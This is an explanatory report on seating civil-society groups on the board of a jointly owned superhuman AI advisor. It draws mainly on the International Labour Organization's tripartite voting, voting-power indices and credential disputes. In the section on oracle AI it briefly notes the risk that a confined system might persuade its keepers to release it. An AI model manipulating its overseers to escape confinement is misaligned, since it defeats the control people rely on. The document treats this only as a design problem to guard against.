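# Seats for civil society and other non-state groups in governing a shared superhuman AI advisor

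## What is a shared AI advisor, and what would a non-state seat on its board be?

An AI advisor is an artificial intelligence system that answers questions but does not itself act in the world, for example by placing orders, moving money or running machinery. It counts as superhuman if its answers are better than those of the best human experts. A shared advisor would belong to a consortium of several states, which would need a board to decide how people may use it. Governments normally fill the boards of the institutions they create. That leaves out people whose state has not joined, and it does little for people whose government ignores or persecutes them. One possible remedy is to give groups other than governments a vote on the board. Two institutions already do this. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), employers and workers vote alongside governments, and at the Global Fund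 to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and people living with the diseases hold voting seats.

### From oracle AI to Scientist AI

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines oracle AI, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning.) A superintelligent system with flawed goals could do enormous damage, and nobody had a general method for getting the goals right, so restricting the system to answers seemed easier. It was still hard, because it raised the problems of how to confine the machine physically, whether it might persuade its keepers to release it, and which questions people could safely ask it. Deciding which questions are safe is as much a political problem as a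 technical one, and a board would have to deal with it.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who directs research at the Canadian nonprofit LawZero, wants to train a system that never acquires goals, rather than confine a finished superintelligence like the oracle of 2012. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) named this design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer. For forecasts that can change what they predict, the team proposed that the system answer as if it did not exist, and that a guardrail withhold any answer whose release would, for instance, sway an election.

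*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the design a mathematical form. The method starts by relabelling the training data so that "someone claimed X" and "X" become separate statements. The system, called the Predictor, then learns to estimate how probable one statement is given others, and the training never rewards it for what happens after people read its answers. The paper's theorem states that, under stated assumptions, such training will rarely produce a dangerous Predictor, because serious harm would require coordinated errors across a great many answers and nothing in the training pushes towards that coordination.

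The guardrail is the part that matters most to a board. It blocks an answer when giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance of some serious harm at 1 in 1,000 if it doesn't answer and 1 in 100 if it does. The difference in log-odds is about 2.3 in natural logarithms, so a threshold of 2 blocks the answer and a threshold of 3 allows it. People have to choose the threshold and decide what counts as harm, because the mathematics doesn't determine either.

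All of this is still theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments still to come. The relabelling step has a set of requirements but no algorithm yet. An outside critique, the forum essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the design would have the same alignment failures as AI agents and that the method for building it is inadequate on practical and theoretical grounds.

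Even a complete success would not address deliberate misuse by humans, which Bengio and colleagues put outside the scope of their argument. If a secret police force asked who probably wrote an anonymous pamphlet, an honest Predictor would do harm by giving its best estimate. The guardrail would stop the answer only if whoever configured it had counted persecution as a harm. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from building the Predictor into a larger system that acts, so somebody would have to keep enforcing the rule that it only answers questions.

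### Proposals for joint control

Proposals for joint international control of advanced AI differ in what they want states to share. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discussed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread the benefits of the technology, along with a joint safety project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) went further and proposed making it illegal to train models above a set amount of computing power anywhere except at one secure facility. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five concepts behind the phrase "CERN for AI" and no consistent view of its form or purpose. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), states would jointly prevent superintelligence instead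 of sharing it, and the governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China. The most detailed plan for shared ownership comes from the research organisation Forethought. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) used as its model the international body that states founded to own a global satellite communications network, and its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) added a draft treaty. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Forethought's plan is for systems that act as well as answer, so it only partly fits an advisor.

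No such board exists. By November 2026, governments had produced declarations and talks, none of which amounted to joint ownership of a system. In September, leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission asked United Nations members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative on AI for science (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). Washington and Beijing have discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) described it as not yet operational. After the leaders met in Shenzhen, President Trump said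 that he and President Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports nothing more specific on the subject.

### What the board would decide

Forethought's draft treaty sets apart a class of "major decisions", including which company builds the system, what limits its written values must respect, when to deploy it, whether to turn away a state that wants to join, and whether an outside state is in good standing. For a system that only answers questions, the decisions that affect ordinary people are somewhat different.

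- Who may ask. The board could reserve the advisor for member governments, extend it to hospitals and universities, or open it to anyone. At present companies make this choice themselves: in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion essay.
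- Which questions the advisor refuses. This covers the guardrail's threshold and the definition of harm. A board of governments might readily agree to block recipes for weapons. It might find it harder to block questions that help a member government watch its own citizens.
- Which answers the board publishes. A private answer about next year's grain harvest is worth a great deal to the one government that has it, and publication would remove that advantage. Publication also spreads whatever is dangerous in an answer.
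- Who checks the answers. If the advisor outperforms every expert, no expert can simply mark its work. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a person or another AI could ask it to justify each step of an argument. Somebody must still choose the checkers, and decide whether they may see the record of who asked what.
- Who can lose access. Forethought's plan would shut countries that are not in good standing out of AI-related trade.

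Users have already lost access to AI models that had no shared board. Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, to the public in 2026. The US government then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disabled them, as Persuasion recounts. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argued that the motive was domestic cybersecurity and that officials had not seriously considered the effect on allies. If he is right, whole countries lost a service through a decision that was not about them, and they had no forum where they could object. A shared board would at least give member states that forum, but it would not by itself give one to anyone else.

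### Non-state groups and the seats they might hold

A non-state constituency is a group other than a government that holds a seat and chooses who fills it. If a government puts a union leader on its national delegation, her union does not hold a seat, because the government chose her and can remove her. An independent expert whom the board invites for her knowledge does not represent a constituency either.

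These groups base their claim to speak on different things. Unions have members who pay dues and usually elect officers, so a union delegate's authority can be traced to workers' votes, though only the votes of those who joined. Employers' organisations speak for their member firms on issues such as wages and hiring. A single company speaks for itself and its owners, and on this board it might be the firm that built the advisor, with a contract at stake. NGOs organise around a cause. Their supporters and donors can hold them to account more easily than the people they campaign for, who usually never voted for them. Affected communities, such as patients, base their claim on their experience of living with the problem at issue. Foundations spend an endowment, answer to their trustees, and mainly bring money to a board.

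People could also take part as individuals, rather than through an organisation that holds a non-state seat. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and stay independent of both AI laboratories and national governments.

A group's powers on a board depend on its status. A group with a voting seat can help pass or defeat a decision. A group that can speak but not vote can raise an objection and have it recorded, but the voting members can overrule it without responding. An observer attends without a vote and is sometimes allowed to speak. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) noted that CERN lists some organisations as observers. Observer status may still be valuable on an AI advisor's board, because a group that sees the board's papers can learn which questions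 the advisor refuses to answer. Consultation is weaker than any of these. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* recommends that a joint safety project draw on expertise in civil society, but leaves open whether civil society groups should have any power over the project.

The number of non-state seats is a poor guide to their influence unless one also knows the voting rule, because a vote can be nearly worthless. In Forethought's plan, companies may buy shares but only countries vote, a restriction meant to make the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments. If the founders dropped the restriction and gave a patients' group a small vote, the United States, with 52% of the votes, would still decide every ordinary matter alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The nine founders together hold 67% of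 the votes, enough to pass a major decision if they all agree, so the patients' vote could matter only on major decisions that divided the founders. Forethought chose this imbalance because it expects the plan to be more feasible if countries other than the United States have real influence over relatively few decisions.

### Three ways to go unrepresented

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that a joint project faces fewer doubts about its legitimacy if its members are democratically accountable and come from all regions of the world. Forethought concedes that its own list of founders fails this test and is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the list as perhaps the only feasible one. Even a board with members from every region could leave out different people for different reasons, as three invented people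 show.

Forethought's plan excludes Taiwan from the founding members to improve the chance that China will join. Taiwan could apply for ordinary membership later, but the board could refuse it by a supermajority. If Taiwan stayed outside but in good standing, a doctor in Taipei might get cheap, restricted access to the system. Her access would then depend on a board on which no member is accountable to her. Admitting Taiwan would solve this problem, at least formally, without a non-state seat.

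A gay man with HIV may live in a country that belongs to the consortium but criminalizes sex between men. His government formally represents him on the board, but it may vote to have the advisor refuse questions about sexual health, or press to see the record of who asked them. Admitting more states does not help him, and giving his own government more votes makes matters worse. He needs a board member whom his government did not choose and cannot remove.

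A woman who sells cooked food from a street cart could lose representation when the board adds non-state seats. Her state is a member and holds fair elections, so she starts out better placed than the doctor or the man with HIV. If the board then adds five seats for unions, employers' organisations and patients, she could not join any of the groups that hold them, because she has no employer, employs nobody, belongs to no union and is in good health. If her government had one of the original ten votes, it would now have one of fifteen, and a reform meant to widen representation would have reduced hers.

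## How do employers and workers vote in the International Labour Organization?

The ILO has 187 member states and writes international labour standards on matters such as working hours and the protection of children. It dates from 1919, and its constitution was originally Part XIII of the Treaty of Versailles, as the political scientist Marieke Louis (2019) notes in *Who Decides?*. From the start, governments have shared its votes with employers and workers, an arrangement called tripartism. Governments hold half of the votes, and employers and workers hold a quarter each.

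### Why governments shared their votes, and why they kept half

The preamble to the *Constitution of the International Labour Organization* (2021 edition) gives two practical reasons for creating the organisation. Harsh working conditions were causing unrest that endangered world peace, and any country that failed to improve them stood in the way of others that wanted to. The preamble does not mention votes, but these reasons suggest why governments gave some to workers and employers. Workers who distrusted their governments would probably not have been satisfied with standards written by those governments alone. Employers would have to apply the standards and bear much of the cost, so they could obstruct rules they had no say in.

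The governments' half of the votes makes more sense given that a convention, as the ILO calls its treaties, binds only the states that ratify it, and each government has to put it before its lawmakers. Adopting a convention takes two thirds of the votes cast. If each of the three groups had a third of the votes, employers and workers could adopt one without any government's support, and probably no state would ratify it. Because governments have half, employers and workers need some governments' support, and governments can't adopt a convention alone either.

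Governments also kept some extra control over membership, cost sharing and constitutional amendments. To join the ILO, a state outside the United Nations needs the votes of two thirds of all delegates and two thirds of the government delegates. A committee of government representatives must approve how states share the costs, unless the ILO has made other arrangements with the United Nations. Employers and workers vote on amendments to the constitution, but an amendment takes effect only when two thirds of the member states have ratified or accepted it.

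### The annual Conference

The International Labour Conference meets at least once a year and adopts the ILO's conventions. Each member state sends four delegates: two for the government, one for the country's employers and one for its workers. The government nominates all four, but it must agree on the employer and worker delegates with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. Under Article 4 of the ILO Constitution, every delegate votes individually, so a worker delegate may vote against their own government. Countries don't get extra votes for having a larger population or contributing more money. The United States, which was paying 22% of the regular budget when Louis wrote, has four delegates, as does Barbados.

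Under Article 4, if a state nominates only one of its employers' and workers' delegates, that delegate may speak but not vote. This stops a government from giving employers an advantage at the Conference by leaving the workers' seat empty. As a side effect, the country loses both of its non-government votes while the government keeps its own two.

Most matters need a simple majority of the votes cast, and a vote is void if fewer than half of the delegates attending take part. Conventions need a two-thirds majority. In June 2026, the Conference adopted Convention No. 193, on work arranged through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and food delivery, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The government delegates of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and those of the United Kingdom and India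 abstained, according to The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). Each government has two votes, so the United States and New Zealand account for at most four of the eight votes against. Neither government could veto the convention, but both can decline to ratify it, and the United States probably will decline, according to The National Law Review.

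### The Governing Body

Between Conferences, the ILO's Governing Body runs the organisation. It meets three times a year, sets the Conference's agenda, prepares the budget, and elects the Director-General, who heads the staff. It can also launch inquiries into states that break conventions. The Governing Body is more like the board of an AI advisor than the Conference is, because it is small and its decisions take effect without ratification.

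The ILO's Governing Body has 56 voting members, of whom 28 represent governments, 14 employers and 14 workers. The employers' delegates at the Conference elect the employer members and the workers' delegates elect the worker members, so these 28 people represent their group worldwide, not a country. A state's power therefore does not automatically carry over to its unions or firms. Louis points to Roy Trotman, a trade unionist from Barbados, who chaired the workers' group from 2002 to 2011. Russia has a guaranteed government seat, but after the 2017 elections its employers and its workers each had only a deputy member, who cannot vote. The International Organisation of Employers counts 66 deputies, with 28 for governments and 19 for each of the other groups.

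Ten of the 28 government seats are reserved for the "Members of chief industrial importance". These are currently Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Louis dates the last change in the list to 1983. The other government delegates at the Conference choose the states for the remaining 18 seats. A reserved seat carries one vote like any other, so its advantage is that the holder never has to win an election. African governments have long wanted to abolish the reserved seats or gain one.

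An amendment that would abolish the seats reserved for ten states on the Governing Body has been waiting for ratifications since 1986. It needs the agreement of at least five of the ten, so any six can block it by not ratifying. The Governing Body decides which states hold these seats after an impartial committee has considered the question. In spring 2026 it agreed to make a new determination and put the matter on its November agenda, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026).

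### How many governments a proposal needs

If all 56 members vote, a majority is 29. The governments together have 28 votes, and so do the employers and workers together. Every majority therefore includes at least one government and at least one employer or worker. No single member can settle ordinary matters alone, whereas the United States could under Forethought's plan.

How many governments a proposal needs depends on how employers and workers vote. The table covers the case where everyone votes and employers and workers each vote as a united group. Its Conference figures are based on full delegations from all 187 states, which would have 748 votes in total. A convention would then need 499.

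| Non-state support | Needed in the Governing Body | Needed to adopt a convention at the Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Employers and workers | 1 of 28 governments | 125 of 374 government delegates |
| Only one of the two groups | 15 of 28 governments | 312 of 374 government delegates |
| Neither group | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |

The election of the Director-General in November 2026 shows how much the first row can matter. A winner needs votes from more than half of the 56 members entitled to vote, so abstentions do not reduce the number of votes needed, according to The Rio Times' *UN Labour Body Re-Elects Togo's Houngbo* (2026). Gilbert Houngbo, the incumbent, faced Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister, and Javier González-Olaechea, a former foreign minister of Peru. On 30 October the IOE and the International Trade Union Confederation, the largest union federation, endorsed Houngbo at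 the same time, according to RTVC's *Yolanda Díaz retira su candidatura a la dirección de la OIT*. González-Olaechea withdrew within days. Peru's government said that in a tripartite organisation the two endorsements amounted to re-election.

Díaz remained a candidate until the morning of the vote. According to unnamed sources of the newspaper El País, cited in Libertad Digital's *Yolanda Díaz retira su candidatura a la OIT antes de una votación* (2026), she had more support than Houngbo among the 28 governments, but almost all the employers and most of the unions opposed her. If Houngbo had the votes of all 14 employers and 10 of the 14 workers, he would have needed only five governments to win, even if the other 23 had backed Díaz. After she withdrew, he won 51 votes, with five abstentions, as Arab News' *Former Togo PM re-elected as UN labor agency chief* reports.

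This evidence is only suggestive, because the contested vote never took place and nobody outside the negotiations can check the count. Díaz also complained that the leaders of the union confederation had denied unions a free vote. If she was right, the workers' group's strength came partly from pressure on its own members, and a union that preferred Díaz had less say than a seat would normally give it.

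### The Shapley-Shubik index

Employers hold a quarter of the votes on the Governing Body, but their share of the power may be larger or smaller. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, imagines a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two members make a majority and no member has one alone, so all three are equally powerful.

In a 1954 paper, *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power and applied it to the United States Congress, among other bodies. If voters join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, the voter who brings the total up to a majority is pivotal. A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders of joining in which that voter is pivotal.

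Suppose first that each of the three groups on the Governing Body votes as one, so that they can join a coalition in six possible orders. If governments join first, they have 28 votes and the next group is pivotal. Employers are pivotal in one of these orders and workers in the other. Governments are pivotal in the remaining four orders, where they join second or third. Governments therefore have an index of 2/3, and employers and workers have 1/6 each. The result is the same for a convention at the Conference, because united governments again need exactly one of the other two groups. The Penrose-Banzhaf index, which counts coalitions instead of orders, gives a ratio of 3 to 1 to 1, or 60% for governments and 20% for each of the other groups. Governments have the advantage on both indices, but it is smaller on the Penrose-Banzhaf index.

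If the 28 governments instead vote separately while employers and workers each stay united, the employers are pivotal in about 26% of the possible orders of the 30 voters. The workers are pivotal in the same share, which leaves 48.5% for the governments, or roughly 1.7% each. The employers, with 14 votes, are pivotal when the voters ahead of them hold between 15 and 28 votes. That requires 15 to 28 governments ahead of them if the workers are behind, or 1 to 14 governments if the workers, with their own 14 votes, are also ahead. Employers and workers can occupy 30 × 29 = 870 different pairs of places in the order. The employers are pivotal in 105 pairs with the workers behind them and in 119 with the workers ahead, a total of 224.

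The employers' and workers' indices each rise from 17% to 26%, with no added seats, only because the governments stop voting together. United governments need just one of the two groups to pass a proposal, and they can choose whichever asks for less. When governments are divided, anyone who wants to pass a proposal has to collect their votes one by one, so a group that brings 14 votes at once matters far more than any single government. Most of the increase comes with the first split. If the governments form two camps of 14, the Governing Body has four equal blocs, any three of which make a majority, and each bloc has an index of 25%.

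A higher threshold helps the united groups a little more. Under the two-thirds rule, employers and workers each have about 30% of the voting power at a full Conference where all 374 government delegates vote separately.

The effect is extreme if employers and workers vote together. A bloc of 28 facing 28 separate governments is pivotal in 28 of the 29 places it can take in the order, which gives it an index of about 97%. The same is true of 28 governments voting together against 28 employers and workers who vote separately. A group with half of the seats can therefore have almost all of the voting power or very little, depending on which half votes as a bloc.

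The index is calculated as if every order of joining were equally likely, so it assumes that employers are as likely to side with workers as with governments. In reality, employers and workers often disagree, as they do over the right to strike. If they took opposite sides on every question, their 14 votes each would cancel out, and a proposal would pass exactly when at least 15 of the 28 governments supported it, just as if employers and workers had no votes. When they agree, as most of them did about Houngbo, they have much more power than the index suggests. How much power the seats give them therefore depends on how often the two groups agree.

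### Decisions without a vote

Napel accepts that such an index may not help much in predicting a particular vote, where shared interests, bargaining skill and friendships can matter more than the rules. He defends it for comparing the roles that rules assign and for designing rules before anyone knows which disputes will come up. People planning a board for an AI advisor would also have to design rules without knowing the disputes, but the ILO's practice suggests that they should not rely too heavily on the index.

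Louis found that the ILO takes most of its decisions by consensus and that votes are becoming rarer, with the notable exception of the election of the Director-General. Under consensus, members negotiate until nobody objects strongly enough to stop the decision. A group with a quarter of the seats may be able to hold out as effectively as one with half, and the index does not measure this ability. The voting rules probably still matter, because a group that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle.

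Governments at the ILO are also only partly united. About thirty of them, including the main contributors to the budget, belong to an informal group of industrialised market economies (IMEC), which formed in 1978. It meets almost every day during the Conference and often speaks through one representative. Government officials from Britain and Japan told Louis that IMEC mattered more to them than their regional groups. It has no formal status or votes of its own, so it does not appear in a count of seats.

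Experience also affects each group's influence. Most employer and worker members of the Governing Body serve at least two three-year terms, and some stay for decades. Sanchez Madariaga, a Mexican trade unionist, served from 1954 to 1999. Government representatives change more often, and many delegates told Louis that this turnover and regional divisions reduced the government group's influence in negotiations. Some delegates called the ILO "quadripartite", counting its permanent staff as a fourth party. The staff have no vote, but they prepare the documents the other three groups work from.

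## Who decides who speaks for workers and employers?

A worker delegate who votes as her government wishes effectively gives that government a third vote, so the ILO's division of votes does little for workers and employers unless they have real influence over who votes for them. The same would be true of non-state seats on an AI advisor's board. Each government nominates its country's employer and worker delegates to the ILO's annual Conference, while the international confederations of unions and employers largely choose the employer and worker members of the Governing Body.

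### From nomination to a seat at the Conference

Under Article 3(5) of the ILO Constitution, a member state promises to choose its non-government delegates "in agreement with the industrial organizations, if such organizations exist, which are most representative" of its employers or workers. A government that consults the main unions but then picks a workers' delegate they oppose has broken the rule. The unions still can't send anyone themselves, because only the government can nominate.

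The words "if such organizations exist" cover countries where few workers or employers have organised. India was one in the early 1920s. In a House of Commons exchange recorded in UK Parliament's *International Labour Conference*, the under-secretary for India said the government consulted representative organisations before nominating anyone. Yet the workers' delegate in 1919, 1921 and 1922 was a Mr Joshi of the Servants of India Society, a social work organisation rather than a union. The under-secretary also pointed out that non-Brahmins had represented India's workers in 1920 and 1923. Where unions are weak, the rule leaves the choice largely to the government, which may pick an educated reformer whom few workers helped choose.

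A rival organisation that thinks the government chose wrongly can object to the delegate's credentials, the documents that establish a right to sit. Each Conference elects a Credentials Committee of three, one from each group, to examine objections and report back. The Conference may refuse to admit a delegate by two thirds of the votes cast, the same majority needed for a convention. Governments therefore cannot exclude a trade unionist they dislike without help from employers or workers, and even together, employers and workers cannot remove a delegate who serves the government unless about a third of the government delegates join them.

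If the Conference refuses to admit a sham workers' delegate, the same country's employers' delegate also loses his vote, even if the government chose him properly. Article 4 treats a refused delegate as if the state had never nominated him, and when a state nominates only one of these two delegates, that delegate cannot vote.

The procedure came under strain when dictatorships took over their countries' unions. In 1933 the National Socialists destroyed Germany's free unions, set up the compulsory German Labour Front and sent its leader, Robert Ley, to Geneva as workers' delegate. Workers' delegates from other countries protested and eventually succeeded, but politics seems to have mattered more than the credentials rules, and a more tactful delegate might well have kept his seat. Ley caused a serious diplomatic incident, and the German delegation could not pressure Wilhelm Leuschner, who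 had represented the old unions, into publicly supporting the regime.

### The Dutch unions and the test of 1922

The phrase "most representative" is easiest to apply where one organisation is far larger than the rest. It was harder to apply in the Netherlands in 1921, where religion and politics divided the unions. The largest confederation, a socialist one, had roughly 220,000 members. A Catholic, a Protestant and a neutral confederation had about 155,000, 75,000 and 50,000 members respectively, or some 280,000 in total. The government and these three smaller confederations agreed on P. J. S. Serrarens, a Catholic trade unionist, to represent workers. The socialist confederation and the International Federation of Trade Unions objected.

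The Conference did not want to settle the legal question itself, so it voted unanimously to have the Governing Body seek an opinion from the Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the League of Nations era. The case became the court's first advisory opinion, according to the list in the International Court of Justice's *Series B*. According to an International Court of Justice index of the proceedings, a Mr Mendels spoke for the International Federation of Trade Unions in June 1922. Serrarens spoke for its Christian rival, in effect defending his own seat.

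The objectors argued that the government could not pass over the largest confederation, but on 31 July 1922 the court found the nomination valid. The treaty refers to "organizations" in the plural, so a government may have to deal with several. If the largest one had to consent, it could block a candidate backed by unions that together had more members. The headnote of the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Designation of the Workers' Delegate for the Netherlands* (1922) describes this as rejecting an interpretation that would produce inequitable results.

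The court's test depends on each country's circumstances at the time of the choice. Membership is an important factor but not the only one, and other things being equal, the organisation with the most members is the most representative. A government should aim for agreement with all the most representative organisations. If it can't get that, it must do all it can to reach the agreement that best represents the country's workers. The court thought the purpose was to ensure that governments nominated people whose opinions matched those of the workers or employers they would speak for.

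This was probably the fairest answer available, but it left the minister considerable discretion. The four Dutch confederations had about 500,000 members in total. The three smaller ones together made up a majority, and so did the largest with any one of the others, even the neutral confederation with its 50,000 members. A minister who went by numbers alone could therefore have justified any of four alliances and picked the one whose candidate he liked best. The duty to seek the widest possible agreement limits this discretion, but a committee in Geneva can't easily judge how hard a minister tried.

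### Soviet employers

The Dutch dispute was between genuine unions. When the Soviet Union joined the ILO in the 1930s, it was entitled to send an employers' delegate even though it had no private employers of any importance. It also sent a workers' delegate from unions that the Communist Party controlled. According to *Soviet Employers in the ILO*, nobody challenged the workers' delegate, and the workers' group welcomed him. The worker member of the Credentials Committee praised Soviet entry as a step towards universal membership. A few years earlier, workers' delegates had opposed Ley, whose organisation was no more independent of its country's rulers than the Soviet unions were.

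The employers were in a more difficult position. If they accepted the Soviet delegate, they conceded that an official of a state enterprise could count as an employer, and if they challenged him and lost, the Conference would have confirmed it. A successful challenge would also have deprived the Soviet workers' delegate of his vote, which would probably have displeased the workers' group.

After the Soviet Union rejoined the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1954, Western employers objected to employer delegates from state enterprises in the Soviet bloc, but the ILO's Conference seated them. A reasonable argument for seating them was that the manager of a state steelworks hires people, sets their tasks and has to meet a wage bill, and the ILO constitution doesn't require employers to be private. Excluding such managers would also have made a market economy a condition of full membership.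 The objection is that the state appoints these managers and can dismiss them, so they can't safely vote against it.

A government that controls its country's employer or worker delegate can affect the whole Conference, because governments already hold exactly half of the votes. If all governments voted together, one such delegate would give them a simple majority. To adopt a convention at a full Conference, they would need 125 votes from outside their own group, which they would have if 63 governments controlled both their employer and worker delegates. Governments never agree so completely, but tripartism can still fail without any change to the number of seats.

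### Myanmar

The army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, and opponents of the coup formed a National Unity Government. The junta's labour ministry and the National Unity Government each submitted a delegation to that year's Conference. The Credentials Committee had to consider which of them was the government before it could consider whether that government had chosen the right trade unionist. Neither delegation can take part while two nominations compete, according to Myanmar Now's *ILO deliberation on who represents Myanmar a chance for UN*.

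The junta did not get its seats. In 2022 the IUF, an international federation of food and farm workers' unions, reported that the ILO had rejected the junta's credentials for the second year in a row. The junta had meanwhile issued a news release implying that it was taking part, based on its attendance at a meeting of labour ministers from non-aligned countries held alongside the Conference.

The ILO's refusal to seat a delegation from Myanmar denied the junta recognition, but it also left the country's workers without a vote, including the unions that had opposed the coup. Governments nominate workers' delegates, so a dispute over who governs can leave a whole country without delegates. Seating the National Unity Government's delegation would have avoided this, but the ILO would then have taken a side on which government was legitimate, a question that reaches well beyond labour.

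Later steps have dealt mainly with the junta's conduct. In June 2025 the Conference used Article 33 of the ILO constitution, which allows action against a state that fails to carry out an inquiry's recommendations. ITUC-Asia Pacific's *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* describes the resolution as directed at the military authorities, not the country or its people. The resolution called on governments, employers and unions to make sure that their dealings with Myanmar did not support the junta's violations. Maung Maung, president of the Confederation of Trade Unions Myanmar, addressed the Conference in a recorded statement, partly on behalf of the National Unity Government's delegation. On 6 June 2026 the Conference held a special sitting on forced labour and freedom of association in Myanmar, where IndustriALL (2026), a global federation of industrial unions, called for sanctions. Myanmar's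 unions have therefore been able to make their case at the ILO, though a recorded speech gives them much less influence than a vote would.

### The confederations as gatekeepers

Seats on the Governing Body depend much less on national governments. Louis found that the employers' and workers' elections to it are usually a formality, because the International Trade Union Confederation has already chosen the new worker members and the International Organisation of Employers (IOE) has already chosen the new employer members.

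This can protect the groups from the kind of capture that the Conference's rules allow. The Soviet Union had a reserved government seat, and its employers' and workers' delegates could sit at the Conference, but when it rejoined in 1954, other members made every effort to keep its employers and workers off the Governing Body. A Russian employer first won a place at the end of the 1990s, and a Chinese employer and a Chinese worker followed around the turn of the millennium, all as non-voting deputies. In 2017 the Chinese workers' representative became a full member, while the Chinese employers' representative remained a deputy. Louis interprets this close control as a way to stop the ILO from drifting from its original mandate.

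The present voting system also excludes groups whose independence nobody questions. Christian trade unions, a minority in the world's union movement, asked for proportional elections to the Governing Body, as communists did, but none of the reform commissions since the 1960s has endorsed the idea. Suppose that 60% of the worker delegates agree on one list of 14 names and the other 40% on another. If each delegate votes for a full list and the names with the most votes win, the majority takes every seat. A proportional system would give the minority five or six seats. It would do the same for a bloc of state-run unions with 40% of the delegates, so employers and workers who fear capture have a reason to keep the present system.

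Confederations also shape their members' careers. Roy Trotman, the workers' chair from Barbados, had no powerful national union behind him, but he had the support of the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions, whose president he had been, and later of its successor, which appointed him. Some particularly loyal former delegates go on to jobs in the two ILO offices that handle relations with unions and employers. A trade unionist who has fallen out with the confederation's leaders cannot expect its support or one of these jobs, even if the workers at home support her.

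### Workers and groups outside the two categories

Statisticians would call the street-cart woman's work informal, meaning that labour law and social insurance do not cover it in law or in practice. The ILO's recent estimates put the number of informal workers at about two billion, a little under 60% of the world's workers. Some of them have employers who keep them off the books.

No ILO rule stops informal workers from forming a union. In India, the Self-Employed Women's Association organised street vendors and home-based workers, and won registration as a trade union in 1972 after officials had objected that its members had no employer. But most informal workers have no such organisation, so a government that looks for the "most representative" union will find the established ones. The test also compares organisations only with each other. A confederation with 5% of a country's workers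 is the most representative if its only rival has 2%, even though 93% of workers belong to neither.

An established union may also have different goals from the street vendor, who may want a licence and an end to police raids. Unions generally want informal work to become formal, and Louis reports that union and employer representatives fear that giving NGOs a larger role would entrench kinds of work that harm workers. The union may be right about the long run, and the vendor could gain a good deal from a pension and sick pay. She may still disagree about what should come first, but the union's delegate casts the vote at the ILO.

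Cooperatives also fit poorly into a scheme that separates workers from employers, because the members of a workers' cooperative own the firm that employs them. Some cooperatives felt unjustly excluded as early as 1919 and argued for a wider tripartism. The idea returned as "tripartism plus" under Juan Somavía, who led the ILO's staff from the late 1990s until 2012. It would extend representation to civil society groups whose work overlaps with the ILO's. Supporters can point out that the ILO's standards reach people whom neither unions nor employers' organisations have recruited, such as home-based workers, and that NGOs sometimes know these people better.

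Employers and unions have generally worked together to oppose giving NGOs seats, mainly arguing that NGOs are not representative. A union can open its membership register, and a rival can dispute the figures, as the Dutch confederations could in 1921. An NGO that campaigns against child labour has no register of the children it speaks for. If NGOs had seats, the Credentials Committee would have no obvious way to choose between two that claimed to speak for the same children.

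This is a good reply to an NGO that campaigns for other people. It is weaker against an association of domestic workers or street vendors that has paying members and holds elections, since such a group could pass the same test as a union. Unions also meet this standard only partly, since in many countries most workers don't belong to one.

Unions and employers also resist because they worry that new participants would destabilise collective bargaining, a concern governments share to some extent. A union that signs an agreement can usually get its members to keep it, but a campaign group cannot make a comparable promise. Unions and employers would also lose influence. If NGOs received 14 votes on the Governing Body alongside the existing 56, the employers' and workers' shares would each fall from 25% to 20%. The governments' share would fall from 50% to 40%, and the other three groups could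 outvote them. That may be one reason governments have never agreed on the subject, with some strongly in favour of a wider tripartism and others completely opposed.

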